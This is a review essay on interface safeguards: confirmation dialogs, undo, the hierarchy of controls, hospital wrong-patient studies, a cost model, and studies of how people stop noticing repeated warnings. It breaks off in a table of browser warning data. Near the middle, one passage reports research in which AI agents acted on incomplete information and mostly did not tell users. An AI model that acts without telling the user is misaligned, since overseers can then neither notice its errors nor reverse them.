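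Typing a character's name doesn't help a player who has selected the right character but will regret the deletion tomorrow, because spelling the name gives him no reason to reconsider. Raskin seems right here, apart from the few seconds' delay, and he is more clearly right about fixed phrases. Ponamarev's examples include ConvertKit, an email service that has people type "DO IT" before they remove subscribers. That phrase doesn't identify the subscribers or the reason for removing them. Experiments are needed to show how often people notice that they are typing the wrong name, and researchers have run trials of re-entry and forced delay. A grace period, in which the game waits before erasing the character, would do more than typing for the player who changes his mind the next day.

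## The safety-engineering case for redesign before warnings

The Raskins and the defenders of confirmation argue about what should happen when someone gives a dangerous command. Safety engineers first ask whether the command needs to exist. They rank protective measures in the hierarchy of controls, with redesign at the top and measures that depend on people's care at the bottom. A confirmation dialog ranks low, and undo is hard to place.

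### The five levels

NIOSH is the US government's research institute for workplace safety. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five kinds of measure, in order of preference:

- Elimination removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
- Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
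- Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people with barriers, ventilation or modified equipment.
- Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or rest breaks.
- Personal protective equipment includes gloves, respirators and hard hats.

NIOSH ranks the levels by how much they depend on people's actions. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls work "without significant human interaction", while training and protective equipment require continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. For example, a fixed guard over a blade still protects a tired worker who forgets to put on gloves.

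OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, follows the same order but recommends that employers combine measures when no single one is enough, and use temporary ones while they work on a permanent solution. OSHA also warns against controls that create new hazards, such as hearing protection that stops workers from hearing the alarm on a reversing vehicle.

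*What is a safety ‘control’?*, a 2026 research review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, traces one of the earliest formal versions of the hierarchy of controls to an accident prevention manual that the US National Safety Council published in 1955. That version had three steps: eliminate the hazard, guard it at its source if that isn't feasible, and otherwise protect the operator with equipment. Versions still differ, and one American standard gives warnings their own level, just above administrative controls.

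For consumer products the usual rule is "design out, guard, warn", in that order. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) illustrates designing out with a can of hair spray whose maker switches to a nonflammable propellant. Its example of a guard is a punch press that runs only while the operator holds down two switches, one with each hand, so that the operator's fingers can't be under the punch.

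Laughery and Wogalter also explain why manufacturers sometimes use a warning instead of redesigning the product. In most American cars the front seat reclines almost flat, which is dangerous while the car is moving because the shoulder belt no longer touches the passenger's chest. Manufacturers could limit how far the seat reclines, but they believe customers want the feature, and a tired driver can use it to rest in a parked car. So they put a warning in the owner's manual, but studies find that most people don't know about the danger. Laughery and Wogalter describe a guard that would keep the benefit: the seat wouldn't recline while the engine was running, and the car wouldn't start with the seat down. Similarly, a software designer can keep the delete command, which people need, while making it harder to do harm with it.

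### How a warning fails

A warning works only if the person notices it, understands it, agrees that it applies and acts on it in time. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of people who are about to make an error notice the warning. Of those, 90 per cent understand it, 80 per cent of those who understand accept that it applies to them, and 95 per cent of those who accept it stop in time. The share of errors that the warning stops is then

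0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62.

No step loses more than a fifth of the people who reach it, yet 38 errors in 100 get through. Clearer wording helps only a little. If everyone who noticed the warning understood it, the share of errors stopped would rise from 62 to 68 per cent. Repetition can have a much larger effect, because people stop noticing the warning. If the share who notice it falls from 90 to 30 per cent, the warning stops only about 21 per cent of errors, and no improvement to the later steps can raise that above 30 per cent.

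Simson Garfinkel noticed the confirmation box on his Palm Pilot but misunderstood it. HTTPie's maintainer understood the warning he saw but didn't think it mattered for an empty repository. Habit can also make someone press OK even after they have understood the warning.

Laughery and Wogalter object to using a warning as a substitute for a better design. Their plainest example is a turkey fryer, a tall pot of hot oil on a three-legged stand. The manual includes a warning to keep children and pets away, but a fourth leg or a ring around the base would make the fryer harder to knock over, at little or no extra cost. They still see a use for warnings alongside safer design. A fenced power station, for example, should also have a sign on the fence.

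### Placing software safeguards on the ladder

In *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, Wayne applies the hierarchy to his own accident. As a junior developer, he had two command windows open, one for his own machine and one for his company's live system. He ran a command in the wrong window and lost the live database, which he had to restore from a backup.

The table gives a plausible classification of five safeguards against such an accident. It follows NIOSH's reasoning and differs in places from Wayne's.

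| Safeguard | Closest level | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the permission to delete | Elimination for that user, or an engineering control | Nothing |
| Changing the default to a harmless action | Substitution | Nothing, unless they choose the dangerous action |
| Making deletion recoverable | Substitution, or repair after the harm | Notice the error and restore the data |
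| Delaying the deletion | Engineering control | Notice the error and cancel in time |
| Asking for confirmation | Warning or administrative control | Notice, understand, agree and stop |

A company can restrict access by making a rule or by changing the system. A policy that junior developers must not connect to the live database is an administrative control, and Wayne points out that following it takes effort. Withholding the access keys means that developers would have to make an effort to get around the restriction, but he calls this an engineering control rather than a substitution because someone might set the permissions wrongly. As a safer substitute, he suggests connecting developers to a copy of the database, where even deleting everything would leave the original intact.

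Changing a default protects people without removing any functionality. For example, a clean-up command could list the files it would delete, and delete them only when the user adds an extra option, so that someone who runs it in the wrong window sees a list instead of losing files.

Wayne thinks measures like these suit software particularly well. A hydraulic press has a space where a hand fits, and its makers have to add something to keep hands out. A program can delete only what its developers have enabled it to delete. Changing it is also usually cheaper than rebuilding a machine. At one of his jobs, the rule was to release new versions only at quiet times of day, so the developers added a line to the release script that made it refuse to run at busy times. (They also added an option to override it.)

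Confirmation is harder to classify. Wayne calls a plain confirmation box a "weak" engineering control and one that requires typing a name a "strong" one, but he reports a long argument over whether the second is an administrative control. One way to decide is to ask whether the safeguard works regardless of what the person is thinking. The punch press's two switches protect the operator's fingers in this way, but a box that disappears at a keypress depends entirely on the person's thinking, so it belongs with the warnings. Requiring a typed name falls in between, because it stops people from answering out of habit but they can still copy the name.

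### Where undo belongs

Wayne says backups don't fit into the hierarchy, because it deals with preventing injury and a backup helps people recover from one. Yet he counts a database that never erases anything as a substitution. There, a deletion only adds an entry marking the data as deleted, which a later entry can cancel. With either safeguard, the wrong data disappear and somebody has to restore them.

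The disagreement is about what counts as the harm. If it is permanent loss, recoverable deletion prevents it and is a safer substitute for erasing. But if the harm is that the budget is missing when someone needs it, undo only limits how long it stays missing.

Some older schemes do include repair. Raheemy and colleagues reproduce a list of ten measures from 1973 by the injury researcher William Haddon, who thought of accidents as releases of harmful energy. His fifth measure is to separate the energy from people in space or time, which is roughly what a delay before deletion does. His last two are to detect damage quickly so that it doesn't spread, and to repair it. Raheemy and colleagues also describe a 2014 classification that ranks its measures from most to least effective and puts care of the victims last.

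Ranking first aid at the bottom, below warnings, makes sense for injuries because medicine rarely returns a crushed hand to its earlier state. Undo may be a kind of first aid, but a system that kept a deleted file can restore it exactly. Where exact restoration is possible, there seems to be little reason to rank undo below a confirmation dialog. The original ranking still makes sense for a message that somebody has already read.

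Undo also depends on people, because they have to notice the error in time, but the system keeps the old state without their help.

### One record at a time

Hospitals have tested both a redesign and a display of information to stop doctors and nurses from ordering drugs and tests for the wrong patient in an electronic health record. This is the same slip as deleting the wrong budget. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, note that more than 99.9 per cent of orders go to the correct patient, but the rest could still amount to about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States.

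Researchers usually count these errors by searching for cases where a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes of placing it, then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes. At least 76 per cent of such cases are real wrong-patient errors. The measure leaves out errors that the clinician didn't notice, which are more dangerous. But it does show that people often notice and correct this kind of slip within minutes, which they must do for undo to be useful.

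Clinicians in a 2013 study said they placed orders for the wrong patient after switching to another record to deal with an interruption and forgetting to switch back. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that US safety guidance in 2016 therefore recommended that the software display only one record at a time. This restriction is a forcing function, a design that makes a particular wrong step impossible. *A scoping review of patient safety research* places forcing functions near the top of healthcare's version of the hierarchy and training at the bottom.

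Jason Adelman and colleagues tested the limit in a trial at a large health system in New York between October 2015 and April 2017. They randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to software that allowed either one open record or up to four. The clinicians placed about 12.1 million orders in about 4.5 million sessions, each a series of orders for one patient. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit. The odds ratio was 1.03 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20), so the trial found no benefit. AHRQ's *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions*, from the US agency that funded the research, says the result did not support the official recommendation.

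The trial's weakness was that clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66 per cent of their sessions, so the two groups mostly worked the same way. The emergency department gives a better comparison, because unrestricted clinicians there had more than one record open about two-thirds of the time. The odds ratio there was 1.00, but the interval of 0.83 to 1.20 is consistent with a modest benefit or harm.

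The forcing function may do so little because it prevents a clinician from having two records open, but not from opening the wrong one. An interrupted clinician can close one patient's record, open another's and still lose track. The limit also created new hazards, as OSHA warns that controls can. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians got around it by using a colleague's login or giving verbal orders. The revised guidance no longer recommends the limit.

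### Photographs on the screen

Salmasian and colleagues studied a much less intrusive change in a Boston emergency department. From July 2018, registration staff systematically tried to photograph patients, and the record software displayed each photograph in a banner at the top of the screen, without interrupting anyone or requiring a click. The hospital spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and accessories for taking the pictures.

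The study covered 2,558,746 orders placed over two years. Clinicians placed 23 per cent of them with a photograph on display. The error rate was 133 per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without. After adjusting for differences among patients and among clinicians, the odds of an error were 43 per cent lower with a photograph.

This was a cohort study, so the photographs were not randomly assigned. Staff were less likely to photograph the sickest patients, who might have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. However, clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with the sickest patients, so having fewer of them in the photograph group should have made photographs look less effective.

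The trend over time is a better reason for doubt. After the campaign began, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month. If photographs accounted for the whole gap of 53 errors per 100,000 orders, the department's overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 each month, but the reported fall was 0.19. Photographs may well help, but probably by less than 43 per cent.

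A second study, *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024), found a similar association at three children's hospitals. Across 3.4 million order sessions, the odds of an error were 40 per cent lower when the record had a photograph. The overall error rate also fell, from 31.9 to 24.3 per 100,000 sessions, once all three hospitals were taking pictures. This study wasn't randomized either, but in a simulation that Weatherford and colleagues describe, people recognised wrong-patient errors sooner when the records had photographs, which makes a causal effect more believable. The revised guidance classes photographs as a strong recommendation.

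On the hierarchy, a photograph would rank low. It blocks nothing and works only if the clinician takes it in. The one-record limit ranked high and had no measurable effect. A randomized trial with no effect and two observational studies with a large one are not a fair contest, but they do make it hard to predict a safeguard's success from its level alone. The photograph has the advantage of supplying the fact that the clinician has wrong, as a count of stars might have done for HTTPie's maintainer. It also differs from patient to patient, so people should be slower to stop noticing it than they would an identical warning. (Prompts that make clinicians re-enter a patient's details also reduce these errors, but they slow ordering down.)

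Barcodes on patients' wristbands are a more successful engineering control. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which facilities that identified patients electronically had less than a third as many blood samples in wrongly labelled tubes as those using manual checks. Staff can still bypass the check by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bed. A matching code then doesn't show who is in the bed, just as a pasted database name doesn't show what the person meant to delete.

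### The evidence behind the order

Many safety researchers doubt that the hierarchy has much science behind it. Raheemy and colleagues conclude that it rests more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence. They cite a 2020 study by R. L. Barnett, who examined 66 publications, including 21 versions of the hierarchy, and found that such rankings generally lack a scientific foundation. In healthcare, the 2015 systematic review *An Evaluation of the Effects of Human Factors and Ergonomics* also found no evidence showing which kinds of intervention worked better than others. Even so, England's health service has been training its patient safety specialists to use the hierarchy, according to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*.

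Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, argue that the hierarchy's ranking of safety measures can mislead hospitals. They classified 42 measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned, and found that 35 were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. The hierarchy would rate most of these measures as weak, but Liberati and colleagues fault the hierarchy for that result. They point out that it gives "training" the same rank whether the term means a lecture or a realistic team simulation. It also does not account for whether a measure fits the hazard or whether an organization will support it.

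Their study didn't measure whether any of the 35 administrative measures worked, so it cannot show that the hierarchy ranked them too low. Their point about fit is still persuasive, and the one-record limit is a good example. The same point applies to slips and mistakes. Slips call for a design that makes them harder to commit or lets users reverse them, but mistakes call for information, which the hierarchy ranks below a barrier.

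*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is the best reply to the critics. It reviewed 100 studies of 120 workplace safety measures and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches. Training and coaching reduced them less, and training had little effect without other measures. These results agree with the hierarchy, even if its inventors chose the order by judgement. However, only about a third of the studies were of high quality, the search ended in July 2015, and all the studies concerned physical accidents at work. The review supports considering redesign first, but it doesn't show how a particular dialog compares with a particular undo command.

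Dyreborg and colleagues also found that engineering controls worked best when they didn't depend on a worker's "decision-to-use". Software designers can apply that test to undo as well as to confirmation. A Trash folder that keeps every deleted file meets this standard because the copy exists whether or not anyone expected to need it. Manual backups still depend on users remembering to make one before each deletion, and those who are sure they have the right database are the least likely to do so.

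## What the choice depends on

Whether a particular dialog protects people better than a particular undo command depends on how often they make errors, how serious each error is, and how many errors each safeguard catches. The simple model below combines these quantities. It is only an illustration with assumed numbers, and it measures every loss in seconds of somebody's time.

### The cost of each safeguard

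Suppose people give the same command many times, such as deleting a file. Let

- e be the chance that an action is an error;
- c be the cost of answering a prompt;
- d be the chance that the prompt stops an error;
- L be the loss if an error stands;
- q be the chance that someone notices an error and reverses it in time;
- u be the cost of undoing it.

With a dialog and no undo, people pay c for every action. A share e of the actions are errors, and the prompt lets through a share 1 − d of those, at a loss of L each. The expected cost per action is

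c + e(1 − d)L.

With undo and no dialog, a correct action costs nothing extra. After an error, people either reverse it at a cost of u or lose L, so the expected cost is

e[qu + (1 − q)L].

Setting the cost of undo below the cost of confirmation and collecting the terms in e shows that undo is cheaper when

e[qu + (d − q)L] < c.

If L is very large, the time people spend on prompts and repairs hardly matters, and the better safeguard is the one that catches more errors, which is undo if q is greater than d.

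Suppose that one action in 100 is an error, and that an uncorrected error wastes an hour. A confirmation prompt takes 3 seconds to answer and stops 14 per cent of errors. With undo, people notice and reverse 90 per cent of errors, taking 10 seconds each time. The average time lost per action is then 3 + 0.01 × 0.86 × 3,600, or about 34 seconds, with confirmation, and 0.01 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3,600), or about 3.7 seconds, with undo.

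Answering the prompt takes only 3 of the 34 seconds. The other 31 come from errors the prompt doesn't prevent, so in this example Platt's complaint about wasted time matters much less than the Raskins' complaint that people confirm their errors.

The table gives the cost in seconds per action under some other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Confirmation | Undo |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 34.0 | 3.7 |
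| The prompt stops every error (d = 1) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| People reverse 30 per cent of errors (q = 0.3) | 34.0 | 25.2 |
| Nobody can reverse an error (q = 0) | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Nobody can reverse an error, and the prompt stops 5 per cent (q = 0, d = 0.05) | 37.2 | 36.0 |

Even a perfect prompt would save less than a second per action compared with undo. With the original prompt, undo takes less time per action unless q is below about 6 per cent.

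### When nobody can undo the action

If q is zero, an undo command gives no protection, and the expected loss from acting is eL, or 36 seconds. The prompt then reduces that loss by about 5 seconds and takes 3 seconds of effort, so it is barely worthwhile. If d, the share of errors the prompt stops, falls to 0.05, the reduction is only 1.8 seconds and the prompt is no longer worthwhile. It breaks even when d is c/(eL), or about 8 per cent.

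For a loss of 100 hours, the break-even point is below 0.1 per cent, which supports the case for confirmation dialogs before actions that could cause large, permanent losses.

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2009) used similar arithmetic to argue against security advice. His example is an attack that hits 1 per cent of users a year and takes up 10 hours of each victim's time. Even if advice on avoiding the attack works perfectly, it should take each user no more than 0.98 seconds a day. Otherwise, users together spend more time on the advice than they would have lost to the attack.

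A few seconds per person can also add up to a lot of work. In *More is Not the Answer* (2016), Herley calculates that if two billion people each spend 5 seconds a day typing passwords, the total is 1,389 working years every day. He concludes that anyone who asks for more of people's attention has to show that the benefit outweighs the burden. By that standard, a designer needs a better reason than "just in case" to add a confirmation dialog.

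The choice also depends on the error rate. If q is zero and the other numbers are unchanged, the prompt is worth using only if more than about 0.6 per cent of actions are errors. A system that could estimate the risk of error for each action could therefore show the prompt only for the riskier ones.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a system that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting. At a low probability it did nothing, in the middle range it asked, and at a high probability it opened the calendar and filled in the details. The thresholds could change with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on other work, so the system should require a higher probability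 before it acts.

Recent designs for AI agents keep this structure. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts interruptions, questions and wrong actions as separate costs. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the chance that a tool call is wrong by the seriousness of the consequences, which corresponds to eL. Its controller then chooses among options that include acting, trying the call in a sandbox (an isolated copy where it can do no damage) and asking for approval. The chance of error alone isn't enough to make that choice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that might open the wrong file or email the wrong person, mistakes that can be equally likely even though only the first is easy to correct.

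### How many errors people take back

The value of 0.9 for q may be too high. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) cites a study in which people recovered from up to 90 per cent of the errors they had detected themselves. That figure excludes errors they didn't notice. If people notice half of their errors and reverse 90 per cent of those, q is 0.45, and the expected time lost with undo rises from 3.7 to about 20 seconds, which is still well below 34 seconds.

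The value of q is probably also lower for mistakes than for slips, because only the result, or another person, can alert someone to a mistake. Blavier and colleagues explain that people can learn of a mistake from its result only if they expected something else, can see the effect, are paying attention, and connect the surprise with their own action. A file that vanishes from an open folder meets these conditions much better than a changed setting on another page.

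Heather Alexander's *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (1998) found a similar division in reports of aviation incidents. The reports included relatively few slips, and she suggests that pilots correct them before anything worth reporting happens. Lapses and mistakes mostly came to light because air traffic control stepped in. Her explanation is plausible, but the reports can't show how many slips pilots corrected at once, because those slips would have gone unreported.

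The cost of undoing an action can change as well. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give the example of a shopping agent that places an order and then needs to get back to having the item in its cart. Every step costs 1 unit except returning a delivered item, which costs 10:

- Before the order ships, the agent cancels it, finds the item again and adds it to the cart, for a total of 3.
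- After it ships, the agent has to return the item first, and the total is 12.

Both totals assume that nothing goes wrong. The item may become unavailable while the agent is adding it, which forces another search, and this can happen any number of times. Recovery can therefore take little work on average but have no upper limit, which an average value for u would not show. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an action may need human approval when no acceptable limit exists.

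### What the model leaves out

The model treats d as a fixed property of a prompt, but it probably falls as people see more prompts of any kind. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) describes this effect in economic terms, because every unnecessary prompt uses up attention that other prompts need, and whoever added it doesn't bear the loss. The paper discusses taxing the use of people's attention as one remedy. A needless prompt therefore does more harm than taking up 3 seconds. If a run of them lowers d from 0.14 to 0.05 for an important irreversible action, they add 3.2 seconds to the expected loss each time someone takes that action.

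Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 actions that an AI agent might propose. Software scored each action for risk and sent the riskier ones to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent under the best policy, which sent the reviewer 64 per cent of the actions. Turan assumed this rate of fatigue, so the simulation shows that asking more can make people less safe, but not that it does so in practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found some sign of the same pattern in real work. People reviewing code from AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments, although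 part of that change may have been justified trust.

Designers can also use both safeguards together. If undo works equally well on the errors that get past the prompt, the expected cost is

c + e(1 − d)[qu + (1 − q)L],

or about 6.2 seconds with the original numbers. That is far better than a dialog alone but worse than undo alone. Adding the prompt starts to pay when the loss exceeds about six hours. But even this may flatter the prompt, because the errors it catches may be the obvious ones that people would have reversed anyway. In that case it saves only the time they would have spent undoing them.

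Easy undo might also make people careless, which would raise e. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, gave people a sliding puzzle and made only the undo command take more effort to use. People planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. This finding may not apply to a live database, and trying things out is often a sensible way to learn a program, as Platt argued. With the original numbers, confirmation would become the better choice only if people using undo made errors in more than 9 per cent of their actions, instead of 1 per cent.

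Finally, the model adds up time and losses without accounting for who bears them. Herley pointed out in 2009 that American banks covered most of their customers' losses from online fraud, and that federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. A customer who ignored a warning might therefore have been acting sensibly, because most of L belonged to the bank. Similarly, when an employee deletes a client's records, the employee spends the 3 seconds on the prompt, but the client suffers most of the loss. Undo has the same weakness if only the client would notice the missing records.

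### The quantities in dispute

Designers can time c and u with a stopwatch. Most of the dispute between the Raskins and the defenders of confirmation is about d and q, and it comes down to four questions:

- How fast does d fall with repetition? For an irreversible action with an hour at stake, it matters whether d settles above or below 8 per cent.
- Does effort raise d by enough? If typing a name takes 10 seconds instead of 3, it has to raise d from 14 to about 34 per cent to be worth the extra time for that action.
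- Can a delay, or a system that keeps its old states, raise q? Every 10 percentage points added to q save about 3.6 seconds per action, which is more than the whole cost of answering a prompt.
- What are d and q when an AI agent takes the action?

The closest published model to this one, from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), calculates when a person should check an agent's work during a long task. The model assumes that one wrong step invalidates every later step, so the person has to go back to the last check, find and correct the first wrong step, and wait while the agent repeats the rest. Frequent checks take time, but they leave fewer steps to search and redo.

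In a test with 48 people supervising simulated agents, checks scheduled by a model during the task cut the average completion time to 229 seconds, from 265 with a single check at the end. The checks shortened the task by about 29 per cent when the error came early but lengthened it by 4.5 per cent when it came late. The saving depends on frequent errors. For the shopping task, for example, the model used a 12.5 per cent chance of error at each of eight steps, so only about a third of runs would finish without one. With a more reliable agent, the same model would schedule fewer checks.

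Zhou and colleagues also assume that a person who checks will always find the error, which amounts to setting d at 1. In their preliminary study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they were there to look for errors. Zhou and colleagues model only time and leave financial losses and irreversible harm to future work.

There is less reason for confidence about q, because the person who has to notice the error may not have watched the agent make it, and the agent may not mention it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether agents would act on incomplete information. Some acted much more often when the action was reversible, with increases of 21 to 44 percentage points for four of them in one version of the test. In another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the cases where they did so. An available undo command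 may therefore raise e for some agents, while their failure to tell the user keeps q low.

Even after someone notices an error, reversing it may not work. Waghmare and Sufi argue that an undo command justifies letting an agent act alone only if someone has tested it and made sure that using it won't destroy later work.

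## Do people stop reading repeated prompts?

Experiments consistently find that people look less closely at a warning the second time they see it, and less closely still after more repetitions. The findings vary much more on how often people then ignore a warning they should have heeded. In real browsers in 2013, people clicked through between 7 and 70 per cent of warnings, depending on the type of warning and the browser. Nearly all of this research is about security warnings, so it gives only indirect evidence on d, the chance that a confirmation dialog stops an error.

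### Five days in a scanner

The 2018 study by Vance and colleagues has two parts, a brain-imaging experiment and a field experiment. In the first, 15 people aged 19 to 29 lay in a scanner for half an hour at the same time on five consecutive days. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in different parts of the brain through changes in blood oxygen. A tracker recorded their eye movements. Each day they looked at 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the content was. The images were:

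- 20 security warnings that always looked the same, four times each;
- 20 security warnings that looked different each time, four times each;
- 20 ordinary software screens, four times each;
- 20 ordinary screens that they had not seen before.

The new screens helped separate habituation from tiredness, because a tired person would respond less to everything. Researchers call a warning that keeps changing its appearance "polymorphic". In this experiment, the polymorphic warning appeared once with a symbol, once on a red background, once jiggling and once growing.

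Within each day, activity in the brain's visual areas fell as people saw a warning again. Over the five days, the clearest decline was in the insula, a fold of the cortex outside the visual areas. The average number of fixations (points where the eye rests) per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Even on the fifth day, people still looked at each warning for just over two of the three seconds, although they had little else to look at.

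Attention partly recovered overnight. The first showing of a warning on a new day drew about 0.37 more fixations than its last showing the day before. Each repetition within a day reduced fixations by about 0.25, so they fell by about 0.75 over four showings, and a night's break restored about half of that. The brain data also showed recovery, but it was no longer statistically significant by the fifth day. This supports the advice to keep prompts rare, and suggests that a day between them is not enough for attention to recover fully.

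Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. Eye fixations on changing warnings fell about a third more slowly within a day, and about a fifth more slowly across the week, than those on warnings that stayed the same. Attention did not recover any better overnight for the changing warnings.

Much of the loss seems to happen almost immediately. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing centres at the second exposure to a warning, and further decreases after that. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) describes the same pattern, but it is an earlier report on the 15 people in the five-day study, and largely the same research group produced both results.

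### What brain data add

When someone dismisses a warning in under a second, a record of clicks can't show whether they failed to take it in or took it in and didn't care. Asking them doesn't help much, because habituation happens without their awareness. A weaker response to repeated warnings in the brain's visual areas suggests that some of the habituation occurs before any decision. The 2017 report concludes that the root cause is an involuntary response in the brain, not "willful carelessness".

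That seems too strong, because nobody in the scanner had to decide whether to heed a warning. A driver can recognise a stop sign at a glance and still stop. Vance and colleagues accept this in the 2018 paper, noting that people might pay less attention to a familiar warning because they have already decided to respond safely.

Neuroscientists also disagree about why the response weakens. In their appendices, Vance and colleagues describe one theory in which nerve cells need time to recover after responding, and another in which the brain responds less because it expected the image. They think both processes probably contribute. If expectation plays a large part, a weak response may partly mean that the person has recognised the warning. Researchers would have to study people's choices to find out whether the drop in attention seen in brain scans does any harm.

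### Three weeks of app permissions

For the field experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to install, try out and rank three apps a day on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they began. The researchers pretended to have no connection with the store and said they could not vouch for its apps.

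The analysis covers the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.7 each per weekday. Of these warnings, 2,695 listed a forbidden permission. The warning always had the same design for 55 students and changed each time for the other 47, who got a new set of four designs every four days.

At the start, students who saw a fixed prompt design and those who saw a changing one both rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55 per cent with the fixed design and 76 per cent with the changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next risky app, although this result was barely statistically significant.

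The list of permissions varied from app to app in both groups. So people heed a prompt less when the box around it looks the same, even if it contains specific, relevant information that differs every time. A deletion dialog in which only the file name changes probably has the same problem.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet the group with the changing design stayed more careful. This is a good answer for the 21-point difference between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the group with the changing design also fell by 11 points, which may have been due to false alarms, boredom or some remaining habituation. A new design might also interrupt a learned tap, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate habituation from habit. Three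 weeks is also too short to show whether people would eventually get used to the changes themselves.

### Ordinary notifications and rare warnings

In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation to routine notifications carries over to security warnings that people have never seen. They paid 600 people online to classify pictures of Batman as animated or photographic. After each picture, a small box showed the person's score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. A security message, apparently from one of the websites that the pictures came from, replaced this box after the first picture for some people and after the fifteenth for others, who had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

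One message was a request for the person's location and looked very similar to the score box. By the paper's odds ratios, about 25 per cent of people granted the request when it came first and about 46 per cent when it came after the score boxes. For a request to install a browser extension, which also looked similar, the share who agreed rose from about 25 to 39 per cent, though the evidence for that increase was weaker. There was no reliable change in responses to two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside the file).

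To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. They dismissed the duck about as quickly after 15 pictures as after one, so they were probably not just tired.

The four security messages differed in what they asked as well as in how they looked. Only about 3 per cent of people agreed to save the program even when that message came first, perhaps because they recognised it as a more dangerous request. The researchers also note that people could have become more absorbed in the task by the fifteenth picture. Still, the location request was the same in both positions, and people granted it much more often after the score boxes.

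Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) published a larger paper under the same main title, with two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment. They again found that habituation spreads from notifications to warnings, and that designers can reduce this by making warnings look different or require a different response. A replication by an independent group would be more convincing.

An earlier field experiment also suggests that people stop reading familiar prompts. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice look voluntary reduced acceptance. To distinguish considered answers from automatic ones, they looked at how long people took and whether they opened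 the online help. They did not follow anyone over time, so they inferred rather than observed that years of licence agreements had caused the habituation.

If habituation does spread in this way, making a prompt rare is not enough to get people to read it. People could still dismiss a dialog they see once a year because it looks like the boxes that other programs show them every day.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

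The best evidence that people do heed warnings comes from browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25,405,944 security warnings in Firefox and Chrome between late April and early July 2013. A malware warning means a site may install harmful software, and a phishing warning means it may try to trick people into revealing passwords or similar details. An SSL warning means the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the real site. In every case, people could turn back or click through.

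| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

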